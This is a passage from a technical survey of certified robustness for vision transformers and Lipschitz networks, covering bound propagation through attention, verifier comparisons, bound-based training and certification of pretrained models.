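LipNeXt's advantage is clearer at a radius of 1, which is about seven times the smaller radius. A separately trained LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters classified 41.0% of clean images correctly and certified 22.4%. LiResNet, the only convolutional network in the comparison at that radius, classified 18.8% correctly and certified 14.2%.

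*LipNeXt* studied scaling more systematically on a random subset of 400 ImageNet classes, with a radius of 1. Each row of the next table roughly doubles the number of parameters, either by widening a network of 32 blocks or by adding blocks to a network with 2,048 channels. The entries are certified accuracy in percent.

| Parameters | Widening (channels) | Deepening (blocks) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 22.9 (1,024) | 22.4 (8) |
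| 128 million | 24.5 (1,456) | 24.7 (16) |
| 256 million | 26.2 (2,048) | 26.2 (32) |
| 512 million | 28.2 (2,896) | 26.9 (64) |
| 1 billion | 30.0 (4,096) | 26.8 (128) |

Doubling the parameter count by widening the model adds 1.6 to 2.0 points each time, with no sign of leveling off. Adding depth stops helping after about 64 blocks, even though the Lipschitz bound remains 1 at any depth. With the total fixed at one billion parameters, 32 blocks did best. On the full set of 1,000 classes, going from 1 to 2 billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255.

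Much of LipNeXt's gain from scale is possible only because its blocks need little computation. On a machine with eight H100 processors, a pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for the LipNeXt with 1 billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million. BRONet computes its convolutions through Fourier transforms, which need complex numbers at high precision, whereas LipNeXt needs only matrix products and shifts and trains stably at low precision.

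### Is a network without attention a transformer?

Menon and colleagues classify LipShiFT as a vision transformer, following ShiftViT. The argument for this label is that the network keeps a transformer's layout, turning patches into tokens and alternating between mixing the tokens and processing each one separately. If a network that mixes tokens by any rule counts as a transformer, certified transformers have already caught up with convolutional networks, since LipNeXt beats BRONet at similar size.

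But the layout doesn't separate convolutional networks from transformers well. LiResNet, which everyone calls convolutional, also cuts ImageNet images into 14 × 14 pixel patches before its first block. And LipNeXt's central operation, RᵀS(RX), applies the same weighted combination of a token and its four neighbors at every position. This is a convolution with a cross-shaped filter, although *LipNeXt* calls the network convolution-free. Brau and colleagues also say it emulates a convolution. They discuss LipNeXt at length but report knowing of no transformer with comparable certificates, so they evidently don't consider it a transformer.

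The spatial MLP is a less clear case. Like attention and unlike a convolution, it connects every patch to every other in one step and gives each pair its own weight. But its weights do not depend on the input, so it avoids what makes attention hard to certify.

For certification, it is useful to group models by whether their mixing weights depend on the image. Those of LipShiFT and LipNeXt do not, so both models belong with the convolutional networks. Their results are evidence of what tight bounds and scale can achieve, but not of how well attention can be certified.

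## Propagating bounds through an attention layer

Fixed mixing makes a network easy to bound, but its mixing weights don't respond to the image. Bound propagation can handle weights that do. It computes separate limits on every number in the network, whereas LoFAST tracks a single distance through each layer. If the lower limit on the true class's score minus each rival's score is positive, the network classifies every permitted image correctly.

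### Intervals from pixels to normalization

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each number. Suppose a linear layer computes y = Wx + b, and each input x_j lies within r_j of a center c_j. Then each output y_i lies within

$$\sum_j |W_{ij}|\, r_j$$

of the value it takes at the center. For one layer and one output, this range is exact, but it says nothing about how different outputs move together. Let x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and let the layer compute u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂. Both lie in [−2, 2]. If the next layer adds them, the result is 2x₁, which also lies in [−2, 2]. IBP gives [−4, 4], because it allows u and v to equal 2 at the same time.

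Attention loses more information at each step, beginning with the scores, which multiply an uncertain query by an uncertain key. The bounds on the product of two entries are the smallest and largest of the four products of their endpoints. If an entry of the query lies in [1, 3] and the matching entry of the key in [−1, 2], the product lies in [−3, 6]. This is exact if the two entries vary independently. If they are always the same number in [−1, 1], the product is a square and can't be negative, but IBP still gives [−1, 1]. Each score in ViT-Base sums 64 such products.

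Next, in the softmax, a token's weight rises with its own score and falls with every other score, so it is lowest when its own score is at its minimum and the others are at their maximum. For two scores in [−1, 1], the exact lower bound on the weight is e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e) ≈ 0.119, and the exact upper bound is e/(e⁻¹ + e) ≈ 0.881.

The loss appears when the layer averages the values. Suppose both values equal 1. The weights sum to 1, so the output is always 1. IBP puts it in [0.238, 1.762] because it lets both weights be low or high at the same time. The bounds get looser with more tokens. With the 197 tokens of ViT-Base and the same range of scores, IBP would put this constant output between 0.14 and 7.16.

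Layer normalization divides by a standard deviation, so an upper bound on its output requires a lower bound on the standard deviation. If the intervals for all of a token's entries overlap, the entries could all be equal within those intervals, and IBP's lower bound on the variance drops to zero. Only the small constant η under the square root then keeps the division finite. With η = 10⁻⁶, an entry that may lie 0.1 from the mean gets an upper bound of 100, although no entry in a normalized token of 768 entries can exceed 27.7 before the learned scale and shift.

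### Linear relaxation

Shi, Zhang and colleagues built the first verifier for transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020). Their verifier uses linear relaxation, which bounds each number from below and above by linear functions of the input. In the example above, the functions for u and v add up to (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, and the error disappears.

The product of a query entry x and a key entry y is a curved surface, so it needs a plane below and a plane above. If x lies in [l_x, u_x] and y in [l_y, u_y], Shi and colleagues use

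$$l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y.$$

The lower plane comes from expanding (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0, and the upper plane from expanding (x − l_x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0. There is a proof that no other valid plane leaves a smaller average gap. The formula gives the planes directly, whereas an earlier verifier for recurrent networks had to search for its planes by gradient descent.

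The softmax can be bounded as a chain of simpler steps: an exponential for each score, a sum, a reciprocal and a product. Over each score's range, the straight line joining the endpoints of the exponential curve bounds it from above, and a tangent bounds it from below. The tangent must stay positive over that range because the sum of the exponentials goes into a denominator.

This can make the bounds much looser when the scores have a wide range. For a score in [−1, 1], the tangent chosen by Shi and colleagues' rule has a value of 0.0099 at −1, where the exponential is 0.368. For two such scores, the lower bound on the sum of the exponentials is then 0.02 instead of 0.74, and the upper bound on the reciprocal of the sum is 50 instead of 1.36.

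A verifier can propagate linear bounds through a network backward or forward. A backward pass starts from the quantity being bounded, writes it in terms of the previous layer, and keeps substituting until it reaches the input. Positive and negative coefficients can cancel along the way. A forward pass carries a lower and an upper linear function of the input from each layer to the next. Its bounds are usually looser because the gap between the two functions grows with the absolute values of the weights, which can't cancel.

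In attention, every output token depends on every input token, so propagating bounds backward requires a matrix of coefficients for each pair of positions. Shi and colleagues therefore propagate bounds forward through attention and backward through the rest of the network, which cuts the number of matrices by a factor of n for n tokens. On small models for Yelp reviews, this mixed method certified an average l2 radius of 0.946 in 26 seconds. A purely backward method certified 0.947 in 140 seconds, and a purely forward one certified 0.599 in 12 seconds.

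The reduction in computation depends on only a small part of the input being allowed to change, which suits text better than images. The forward matrices have a column for every input number that may change. Shi and colleagues let only one or two words change, but in an image every pixel can change, so the matrices would need columns for all of them.

The main tests used transformers with up to three layers and 256 numbers per token, on ten reviews of at most 32 words. The table gives the average l2 radius for a change to one word's vector. The last column gives the distance to the nearest real word that changes the model's answer, which is an upper bound on the true radius.

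| Layers | IBP | Linear relaxation | Nearest harmful word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Each extra layer shrinks the certified radius by a factor of several hundred or more with IBP, and by a factor of two or three with linear relaxation. The distance to the nearest word substitution that changes the prediction hardly changes, which suggests that most of the decline comes from looser bounds rather than less robust models. Shi and colleagues left out large pretrained models such as BERT because the methods of the time couldn't bound them tightly.

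They tested no image models. α,β-CROWN, which Havens and colleagues ran on image transformers with up to five layers, also uses linear relaxation.

### Normalization without the division

Shi and colleagues also removed the division from layer normalization, much as CenterNorm later did in LipsFormer. Their linear lower bound on a squared deviation is zero whenever the deviation can be positive or negative. Once a perturbation is large enough for this to happen to many of a token's values, the lower bound on the standard deviation becomes very small.

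For a one-layer model of Yelp reviews, removing the division from normalization raised the average certified radius from 0.019 to 0.483, while clean accuracy fell only from 91.7% to 91.5%. The two radii aren't directly comparable, because the original model normalizes right after the word embeddings and so can use much longer word vectors without changing its answers. Dividing each radius by the distance to the nearest harmful word largely removes this difference in scale. The certified radius was 0.13% of that distance in the original model and 48% in the modified one. With two layers, the figures were 0.016% and 14%.

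### Zonotopes and exact answers

Linear relaxation still bounds each softmax weight separately, so the bounds can allow weights that don't sum to 1. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, added this constraint to a verifier based on zonotopes. A zonotope represents each number as a center plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, each between −1 and 1. Numbers can share symbols, so the zonotope records how they vary together.

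In the example with two scores, the weights are 0.5 + 0.381e₁ and 0.5 + 0.381e₂. If e₁ and e₂ are independent and both values are 1, the output again ranges from 0.238 to 1.762. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 forces e₂ = −e₁, so the output is exactly 1. Nonlinear steps add new symbols, so the verifier has to reduce their number to stay fast. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes the verifier's tests as sentiment classification, like those of Shi and colleagues.

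Liao and colleagues wanted to compute the exact distance to the nearest harmful input, so they replaced the network's softmax with sparsemax. Sparsemax subtracts a common threshold from all the scores and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the weights sum to 1. Scores of 1 and 0.5 become weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and scores of 1 and −1 become 1 and 0.

Sparsemax is piecewise linear, so a solver can represent it exactly, using binary variables for the order of the scores and for which weights are positive. The products of queries and keys remain as quadratic constraints. Liao and colleagues made the solver about ten times faster by bounding the weights within intervals, usually about a tenth as wide as the full range from 0 to 1, and by searching outward from the original input in thin shells.

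The data were time series for lane-departure warnings, not images, and the networks used Shi and colleagues' normalization without division. The sparsemax transformers were generally more accurate than ordinary feed-forward networks of similar size but tended to be less robust. Loose bounds can't explain their lower robustness, since the distances were exact.

### An exact softmax step

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one step of verification exactly for the ordinary softmax. Suppose a verifier has an interval for each of K scores and a fixed number c_j for each token, such as a lower bound on its value's contribution to the margin. The step is to find the smallest average of the c_j, weighted by the softmax of the scores, that the intervals allow.

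Let y_j be the exponential of score j. The weighted average is then

$$\frac{\sum_j c_j\, y_j}{\sum_j y_j}.$$

As one y_j increases and the others stay fixed, this ratio only rises, only falls or stays constant. It therefore reaches its minimum with every score at one end of its interval, which leaves 2^K combinations to check. To minimize the ratio, tokens with small c_j should get as much weight as possible and those with large c_j as little as possible. So if the tokens are sorted by increasing c_j, we need to check only the K + 1 combinations that put the first m scores at their upper limits and the rest at their lower limits, for m from 0 to K.

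With two scores in [−1, 1] and two values of 1, all three combinations give exactly 1. If the values are instead 1 and 2, the exact range is [1.119, 1.881], but IBP gives [0.358, 2.642].

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no valid method can give a tighter certificate using only the score intervals and the c_j. A tighter one would require information about how the scores vary with one another or with the values.

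They combined this step with CROWN, the basic linear relaxation inside α,β-CROWN. They tested l∞ changes of 0.03 (7.65/255) on small networks with one attention layer and a linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. With 49 tokens, the new method certified 92.5% of the correctly classified images, compared with 46.5% for CROWN. With 16 tokens, it certified 77.8%, compared with 20.3% for CROWN. On all ten digits, with 16 tokens, it certified only 1.2%, compared with 0.1% for CROWN.

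The next table covers networks with a complete block, including residual connections and a feed-forward part. For these networks, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi took the better of the two lower limits for each rival class. The certified figures are percentages of all test images, averaged over five training runs.

| Images | Clean (%) | l∞ radius | CROWN (%) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 16 numbers per token | 67.2 | 0.02 | 9.6 | 25.2 |
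| Fashion-MNIST, 32 numbers per token | 70.8 | 0.01 | 45.6 | 48.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 32 numbers per token | 70.8 | 0.02 | 5.6 | 14.0 |
| CIFAR-10 in grayscale | 34.6 | 0.005 | 12.6 | 15.0 |
| CIFAR-10 in grayscale | 34.6 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

Fashion-MNIST contains small grayscale pictures of clothing. At radius 0.02, the wider network's percentages correspond to 70 certificates in 500 trials instead of 28. The gain is greatest where CROWN does badly, because wide score intervals make its softmax approximation loose.

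Preparing the bounds for sorting the tokens takes much longer than the sorting itself. On a similar MNIST network, the combined method took 1.13 seconds per image, of which sorting took 0.0002 seconds. CROWN took 0.11 seconds per image.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also compared the method on small synthetic attention blocks with two slower ones: α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds for each input, and branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller cases. On 24 problems with four tokens of 32 numbers, the new method certified 12 in about 0.04 seconds each, α-CROWN certified 6 in 1.8 seconds each, and branch and bound certified 7 in 395 seconds each. At a radius of 0.03 on a block with a residual connection, however, α-CROWN certified 41.0% and the new method 33.7%.

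Even with an exact softmax step, the bound was still off by 0.205 in a tiny example with one row of attention. Bounding the values separately from the scores contributed 0.157 of this error, and treating the scores as independent contributed 0.048. The largest image transformers in these tests have a single block and no layer normalization, with up to 49 tokens in the simplest version.

### Two planes for every product

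Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, tighten the step before the softmax. Shi and colleagues' lower plane for a product has an equally good counterpart, which touches the surface along the two opposite edges:

$$xy \ge u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y.$$

For x and y in [−1, 1], the first plane is −x − y − 1 and the second is x + y − 1. At x = y = 1, where the product is 1, the first plane gives −3 and the second gives 1. At x = y = −1, the product is still 1, but the two planes' values are swapped.

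Taking the larger of the two planes at each point would be tighter than either, but the result has a crease and is no longer linear. Liu and colleagues therefore write the maximum of two planes f₁ and f₂ as f₁ + ReLU(f₂ − f₁). Verifiers already have good linear bounds for ReLU. A ReLU is never below α times its input for any α from 0 to 1, which gives the lower plane

$$(1 - \alpha) f_1 + \alpha f_2.$$

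Setting α = 0 gives the plane that Shi and colleagues use, and α = 1 gives its counterpart. The average gap is the same for every α, so the best choice depends on how the rest of the network uses the product.

Liu and colleagues' method, BuFFeT, has two versions. One chooses between the planes with a quick rule, and the other searches for the best mixtures by gradient descent. They tested both on ten text classifiers but no image transformers. The classifiers included TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and each had 140 verification tasks. The researchers report clearly tighter results than those of Shi and colleagues on most tasks, especially with the search, but with longer running times.

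### Why the products are hard

A mixture of planes can't remove all the error. In the example, every mixture equals −1 at x = y = 0, where the product is 0. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that this kind of error affects every method that bounds one operation at a time.

The theorem concerns the part of a computation left over after subtracting its best linear approximation at the original input. Methods that treat operations separately assume the worst case of each one, even if no single input produces all those worst cases together. In layer normalization, for example, if a token moves by a distance ρ, the squared changes raise the variance by at most ρ²/d. Bounding each of the d squares separately allows nearly every number to change by the whole distance, so the total is d − 1 times too large. For tokens of 768 numbers, the total is 767 times too large,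 and adjusting the slopes doesn't help.

Ataei also shows that the difficulty of attention comes from the products rather than the softmax. If the query is fixed, each score is linear in its key, and an algorithm can find the exact worst case in polynomial time. If the query also varies and the tokens range over boxes, the problem is NP-hard even for two tokens. In an image classifier, changing the pixels normally changes the queries too.

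Ataei's certificate bounds a whole attention head at once. It treats the products of unknown numbers as entries in one large matrix and requires that matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. A matrix of actual products always meets this condition, and the condition excludes many combinations that separate limits would allow. An exact convex constraint bounds the exponential on one side, and a straight line bounds it on the other. A standard solver then finds the largest output that satisfies all the constraints.

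The error of this certificate shrinks with the square of the radius, while the true change in the output shrinks only in proportion to the radius, so the certificate is relatively more accurate for small changes. Ataei proves that this quadratic rate is the best possible for this relaxation.

The experiments used all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model whose heads have the same dimensions as ViT-Base's. The table shows results for five tokens, all of which can change. The error is the median overestimate of the largest output, divided by the range over which the output can move. The radius is a fraction of each token's length.

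| Method | Error at radius 0.001 | Error at radius 0.01 | Seconds per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 0.083 | 2.17 | 0.01–0.02 |
| α-CROWN | 0.072 | 1.72 | 0.2–0.7 |
| Conic certificate | 0.0093 | 0.098 | 22 |

At the larger radius, CROWN overestimates the output by more than twice its full range, so the bound is of little use. IBP is worse, with errors of 7.2 and 19.2. The conic certificate was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN in every head and setting Ataei compared, but it took about a thousand times as long as CROWN.

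Each certificate covers one direction of one head's output at one position. The changes apply to tokens after layer normalization, and the longest contexts for the full certificate have 13 tokens, compared with 197 in ViT-Base. Ataei tested no image model and leaves certificates for several layers to future work. The possible gain there is large, because on the nonlinear part of whole GPT-2 blocks, the theory predicts that bounding operations separately overestimates the worst case by a median factor of 140. CROWN's measured error followed this prediction closely.

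### Tests with known answers

When a verifier fails to certify an image, the network may be vulnerable or the bounds may be too loose. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* by building 225 problems that they could prove robust by hand. Thirty-five of the problems contain attention.

In 17 of the problems, each query in an ordinary softmax attention layer keeps the same highest-scoring key under every permitted change. A separate bound shows that the layer's output can't change enough to exceed the margin. The other 18 problems use linear attention, which replaces the exponentials with simpler nonnegative functions. One key always dominates the weights, so the output stays close to that key's value. The table gives the number of problems solved and the average time, with a limit of 600 seconds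 per problem.

| Verifier | Softmax attention | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 17 of 17, 138 seconds | 18 of 18, 96 seconds |
| NeuralSAT | 17 of 17, 140 seconds | 18 of 18, 70 seconds |
| PyRAT | 17 of 17, 6 seconds | Not supported |
| Marabou | Not supported | Not supported |
| nnenum | Not supported | Not supported |

Every verifier that could process an attention layer solved all the problems of that type, and the others failed because they didn't support the operations. But these problems are probably easier than those from trained networks, because each has a large enough robustness margin that a fairly crude bound can prove it. Each network also has only a single attention module followed by a classifier, so the problems don't test how errors build up over many layers.

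The tests also uncovered wrong answers, which matter more than failures to answer. Several verifiers reported harmful changes for networks that were provably robust, mostly because of numerical tolerances. This happened, for example, when Troxell and colleagues set the radius to 99.9% of the exact limit for a ReLU network. In a separate test with radii just beyond the exact limit, a popular verifier classified vulnerable ReLU networks as robust because of a bug in how it combined alternative conditions on the output. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

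## Training small vision transformers on propagated bounds

The verifiers in the previous section analyze networks after training. Bound-based training puts the propagated bound into the loss, so gradient descent adjusts the weights until the bound is tight enough to certify robustness. Researchers have developed this approach mainly on convolutional networks and seem to have rarely tried it on vision transformers.

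### The training step

For an image x with true class y, training starts from the box of all images within an l∞ distance ε of x. IBP carries the box through the network and gives, for every rival class i, a lower limit mᵢ on the margin between the scores of y and i. The loss is

$$\ell_{\text{bound}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-m_i}\Big),$$

which is the cross-entropy of the worst-case scores. No image in the box can have a higher loss. If this loss falls below log 2, or 0.69, every mᵢ must be positive, which certifies the image.

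Suppose the true class scores between 3 and 5 and the only other class scores between 1 and 2.5. The worst-case margin is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.47. The loss at the midpoints of the two intervals would be only 0.10. Bounding the margin directly is better than subtracting separate limits, which ignore how the two scores vary together.

Interval bounds can be so loose that training on them at the full radius from the start is unstable. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the remedy that Gowal and colleagues introduced along with IBP training. The radius rises gradually to its target, originally over hundreds of passes through the data. Meanwhile, the total loss

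$$\kappa\,\ell_{\text{clean}} + (1 - \kappa)\,\ell_{\text{bound}}$$

shifts from the ordinary loss (κ = 1) to the bound (κ = 0). Some schedules add a warm-up on the ordinary loss alone.

CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the intermediate layers and a backward linear relaxation for the last step. This gives tighter bounds than intervals alone, but the computation grows with the number of classes. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, removed that dependence with loss fusion, which treats the loss as the network's only output and bounds it directly. Fusion can also tighten the bound. Suppose two rival classes have margins t and −t, where t lies between −1 and 1. Bounding each exponential separately limits their sum to 2e ≈ 5.44. Replacing each exponential with the straight line through its endpoints makes the terms in t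 cancel and limits the sum to about 3.09, which is the exact maximum.

Xu and colleagues measured the cost on four convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. The table gives multiples of ordinary training.

| Training bound | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 1.9–2.5 | 1.6–2.6 |
| Linear relaxation with loss fusion | 2.8–4.1 | 2.3–4.2 |
| Linear relaxation without loss fusion | 4.7–9.0 | 4.6–9.2 |

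Without loss fusion, two of the four networks ran out of memory. The training schedules were also long. The one for CIFAR-10 had 2,000 passes, including 200 of ordinary training and 800 during which the radius increased.

### What the loss requires of attention

The bound-based loss is useful for attention only if the intervals on the scores stay narrow. If a query and a key each have 64 entries of magnitude about 1, and each entry can move by 0.05, then each product can move by up to 0.1025. The score is the sum of the 64 products divided by 8, so it can move by up to 0.82.

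The next table shows how such movements affect the softmax. It assumes 16 tokens with equal scores, so each true weight is 1/16, or 0.0625. The last column gives the IBP bounds on the weighted average when every value is 1, so the true average is always 1.

| Each score can move by | Limits on one weight | Limits on the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.052 to 0.075 | 0.83 to 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.009 to 0.33 | 0.14 to 5.28 |
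| 3 | 0.0002 to 0.96 | 0.003 to 15.4 |

In the last row, the limits on the weight barely constrain where attention goes. They also provide little gradient for training. Narrowing the range of the scores by 0.01 lowers the upper limit on a weight by about 0.004 when the scores can move by 1, but by only about 0.00001 when they can move by 5. In a transformer, a small starting radius therefore helps by keeping the softmax bounds in the range where training can still improve them.

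In Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's small digit classifiers, the bounds can loosen quickly as the radius grows. For networks with 16 tokens that distinguish zeros from ones, the average lower bound on the margin under CROWN was 1.9 at an l∞ radius of 0.02, −8.3 at 0.03 and −74.5 at 0.05. With the exact softmax step, it was 4.6, 2.4 and −2.1 at the same radii. That step consists of sorting and sums, so gradients could pass through it, and it would give exactly 1 in every row of the table's last column. It may therefore be a good candidate for a training bound, but they use it only for verification.

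Training can also narrow the score intervals by shrinking the query and key matrices, but this also brings the scores of different patches closer together. In the extreme case, attention becomes a plain average of the patches, and the model becomes a fixed-mixing network with extra parameters. One could check for this by replacing a trained model's attention weights with their averages over many images and seeing whether accuracy falls.

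Normalization also needs to change, because layer normalization divides by a standard deviation that depends on the uncertain tokens. In the finished network, batch normalization instead divides by a standard deviation saved from training. This makes it a fixed linear map plus a constant, so IBP can bound each of its outputs exactly. Kaulen and colleagues credit Shi, Wang and colleagues with introducing batch normalization to IBP training in 2021, along with a special initialization and regularization. Together these shortened the ramp-up and improved the results.

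### Losses that mix bounds with attacks

Newer losses do not require the bound to cover the whole box at full strength. SABR first uses a PGD attack to find an adversarial image, then propagates a smaller box around it, with sides τ times the original length. With τ = 0.1, a score movement of 1 in the table above would shrink to roughly 0.1. Because the smaller box leaves out some permitted images, the loss cannot certify robustness, and a separate verifier has to do so after training.

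MTL-IBP keeps the full box but gives it less weight:

$$\alpha\,\ell_{\text{bound}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\ell_{\text{attack}},$$

where the second loss comes from an attacked image. With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is pure IBP training. For a transformer, a small α has the advantage that a very loose attention bound doesn't overwhelm the rest of the loss.

### One image transformer and one text transformer

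The clearest example of an image transformer trained with an IBP loss is one of two small vision transformers in a benchmark that Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*. It has three layers, three heads and patches 8 pixels wide, which gives 16 patches for a CIFAR-10 image, and it uses batch normalization instead of layer normalization. Its developers trained it on PGD attacks and added the IBP loss with a weight of only 0.01, much as in MTL-IBP with a small α. It classifies 62.21% of clean images correctly.

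The benchmark contains 200 instances, each consisting of an image and a radius within which the class should not change. The competition verified 79 of them. Brix and colleagues do not report separate figures for the model with the IBP term and the one without, so the total doesn't show whether the term helped. The organizers ran the benchmark again a year later. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that many instances again ended without an answer and that most successful proofs took 15 to 30 seconds.

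Stronger evidence comes from text. Xu and colleagues trained a transformer to classify the sentiment of film reviews when an attacker can replace up to six words with synonyms. Their software derives the bounds automatically for nearly any network written in PyTorch, and gradients can pass through them. The table compares the results, in percent, of ordinary training and training for six substitutions.

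| Training | Bound for the certificate | Clean | Certified, 1 word | Certified, 6 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | IBP | 82.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ordinary | Linear relaxation | 82.0 | 65.0 | 38.7 |
| IBP | IBP | 78.4 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| IBP with a backward linear step | Same as in training | 78.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 |

Training on the bounds raised the accuracy that IBP could certify from 0.6% to 76.6% and lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points, so attention evidently doesn't prevent IBP training from working. But synonym substitutions are much easier to certify against than pixel changes. Each word has a short list of substitutes that mostly carry the same sentiment, so the network can learn to treat them alike with little loss of accuracy. The identical results for one and six substitutions fit this explanation. In an image, an attacker can change every patch at once, in any direction, and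 the same small change of color may matter in one place and not in another.

One image model trained with an IBP weight of 0.01 is far too little evidence to conclude that bound-based training fails for vision transformers. None of the work described here reports a serious attempt at a large IBP weight that failed, though there may be unpublished failures. Researchers have probably neglected vision transformers partly because convolutional networks are more convenient. Kaulen and colleagues call CNN7, a convolutional network, the de facto standard for evaluating certified training, and a new loss is easiest to compare with the old ones on the same network.

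### Adversarial training with a stronger verifier

At very small radii, a transformer may not need bounds in its loss. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, trained four small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with PGD attacks of up to 1/255 and then verified them at the same radius. They chose adversarial training because ordinarily trained networks can be verified only at much smaller radii. They list squares and square roots among the models' operations, which suggests that these transformers kept the division in layer normalization.

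Their verifier, GenBaB, is part of the current α,β-CROWN. It uses branch and bound. When the linear bounds are too loose, it splits the interval of one number inside the network and bounds the two halves separately. For the product xy with both factors between −1 and 1, the lower planes of the previous section gave −1 instead of 0 at x = y = 0. When a split restricts x to between 0 and 1, one of the planes becomes −x, which gives the correct value of 0 at that point.

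The obvious place to split a ReLU is at zero, but products and exponentials have no obvious splitting point. GenBaB therefore computes good splitting points in advance, once per model, and stores them in a table. This took 746 seconds for a vision transformer. The table for products occupies 800 megabytes. To choose which number to split, GenBaB estimates how much each split would improve the final bound. All the experiments ran on a single GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2017.

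Shi, Jin and colleagues first removed the images that plain CROWN could verify and those that an attack could break. The table shows how many of the remaining instances each method verified, with a limit of 300 seconds per instance for branch and bound.

| Layers | Heads | Instances | Zonotopes | α,β-CROWN without splits | Splits at ReLUs only | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
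| 1 | 6 | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 | 3 | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 | 6 | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Splitting increased the number verified from 22 to 242 out of 300. Almost all of the gain came from the ReLUs in the feed-forward blocks, since splitting only those verified 235. Splitting inside attention may have added little because the bounds there were already tight enough in these models, or because it was too inefficient to help within five minutes.

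These counts exclude both the easiest certificates and the images that an attack can break, so they are not certified accuracy. A count of 65 out of 72 is a poor guide to the share of the whole test set that can be certified. The radius is also only 1/255, while the smaller of the two radii at which Kaulen and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 is 2/255. Shi, Jin and colleagues trained no matching transformers with an IBP term, so the benefit of adding one is unknown here as well.

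### How to tune and compare such models

Every loss in this section has a setting that trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore argue that a single published setting is a poor basis for comparing methods, and they compare Pareto fronts instead. A model belongs to the front if no other model is at least as good on both measures and better on one. For example, a model with 62% clean and 40% certified accuracy and another with 58% and 45% can both belong, but a third with 57% and 43% is excluded because it is worse than the second on both measures.

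To find these fronts, Kaulen and colleagues tuned all the settings of each method together, including the learning rate, the warm-up and ramp-up lengths, the training radius and the loss weights. They ran an automated search three times, with 100 trials each. During the search, they estimated certified accuracy with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN. They then ran full verification with α,β-CROWN only on models on or near the final front.

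The search showed that older methods had been undertuned. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained nearly six points of clean accuracy over its best published results. The gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the bound, which later work had dropped as unnecessary, was important for both IBP and CROWN-IBP. Researchers had missed gains of this size on the most studied network in the field, so a single transformer trained with an IBP weight of 0.01 is very little evidence of what the method can achieve.

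Kaulen and colleagues also criticize the common practice of tuning on test images. When they tuned on a fifth of the training data instead, every front they obtained on CIFAR-10 was strictly worse, so earlier evaluations had overstated how well these methods generalize. Reducing the verification limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image did not change the final CIFAR-10 fronts. At 2/255, it cut the total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR.

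A fair test on transformers would follow the same protocol, varying α upward from zero (plain adversarial training) and giving the transformer and a convolutional network the same search budget. However, the protocol's use of fast verifiers to rank candidates may need to change. In the experiments of Shi, Jin and colleagues, α,β-CROWN without splits verified fewer than a tenth as many of the harder instances as GenBaB did. A search guided by fast verifiers could therefore discard transformers that a stronger verifier would certify. Running GenBaB with a short time limit on a small validation sample would show whether it ranks the candidates the same way.

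## Certifying transformers that are already trained

The image transformers in the previous section had at most three layers and were trained from scratch. Most vision transformers in use are far larger and were pretrained on millions of images without regard to certification. To certify such a model, one can change its weights until its Lipschitz bound is small enough, or leave the weights alone and take a vote over its predictions on many altered copies of each image.

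### Lowering the bound of a pretrained model

*CertViT*, by Kavya Gupta and Sagar Verma, takes the first approach. They replace dot-product attention with L2 attention, the distance-based form with a finite bound. They then freeze the other layers of the encoder and train the new attention for 40 to 70 passes through the data. This step lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points across fourteen models pretrained on ImageNet. ViT-Base, for example, went from 78.8% to 77.8%.

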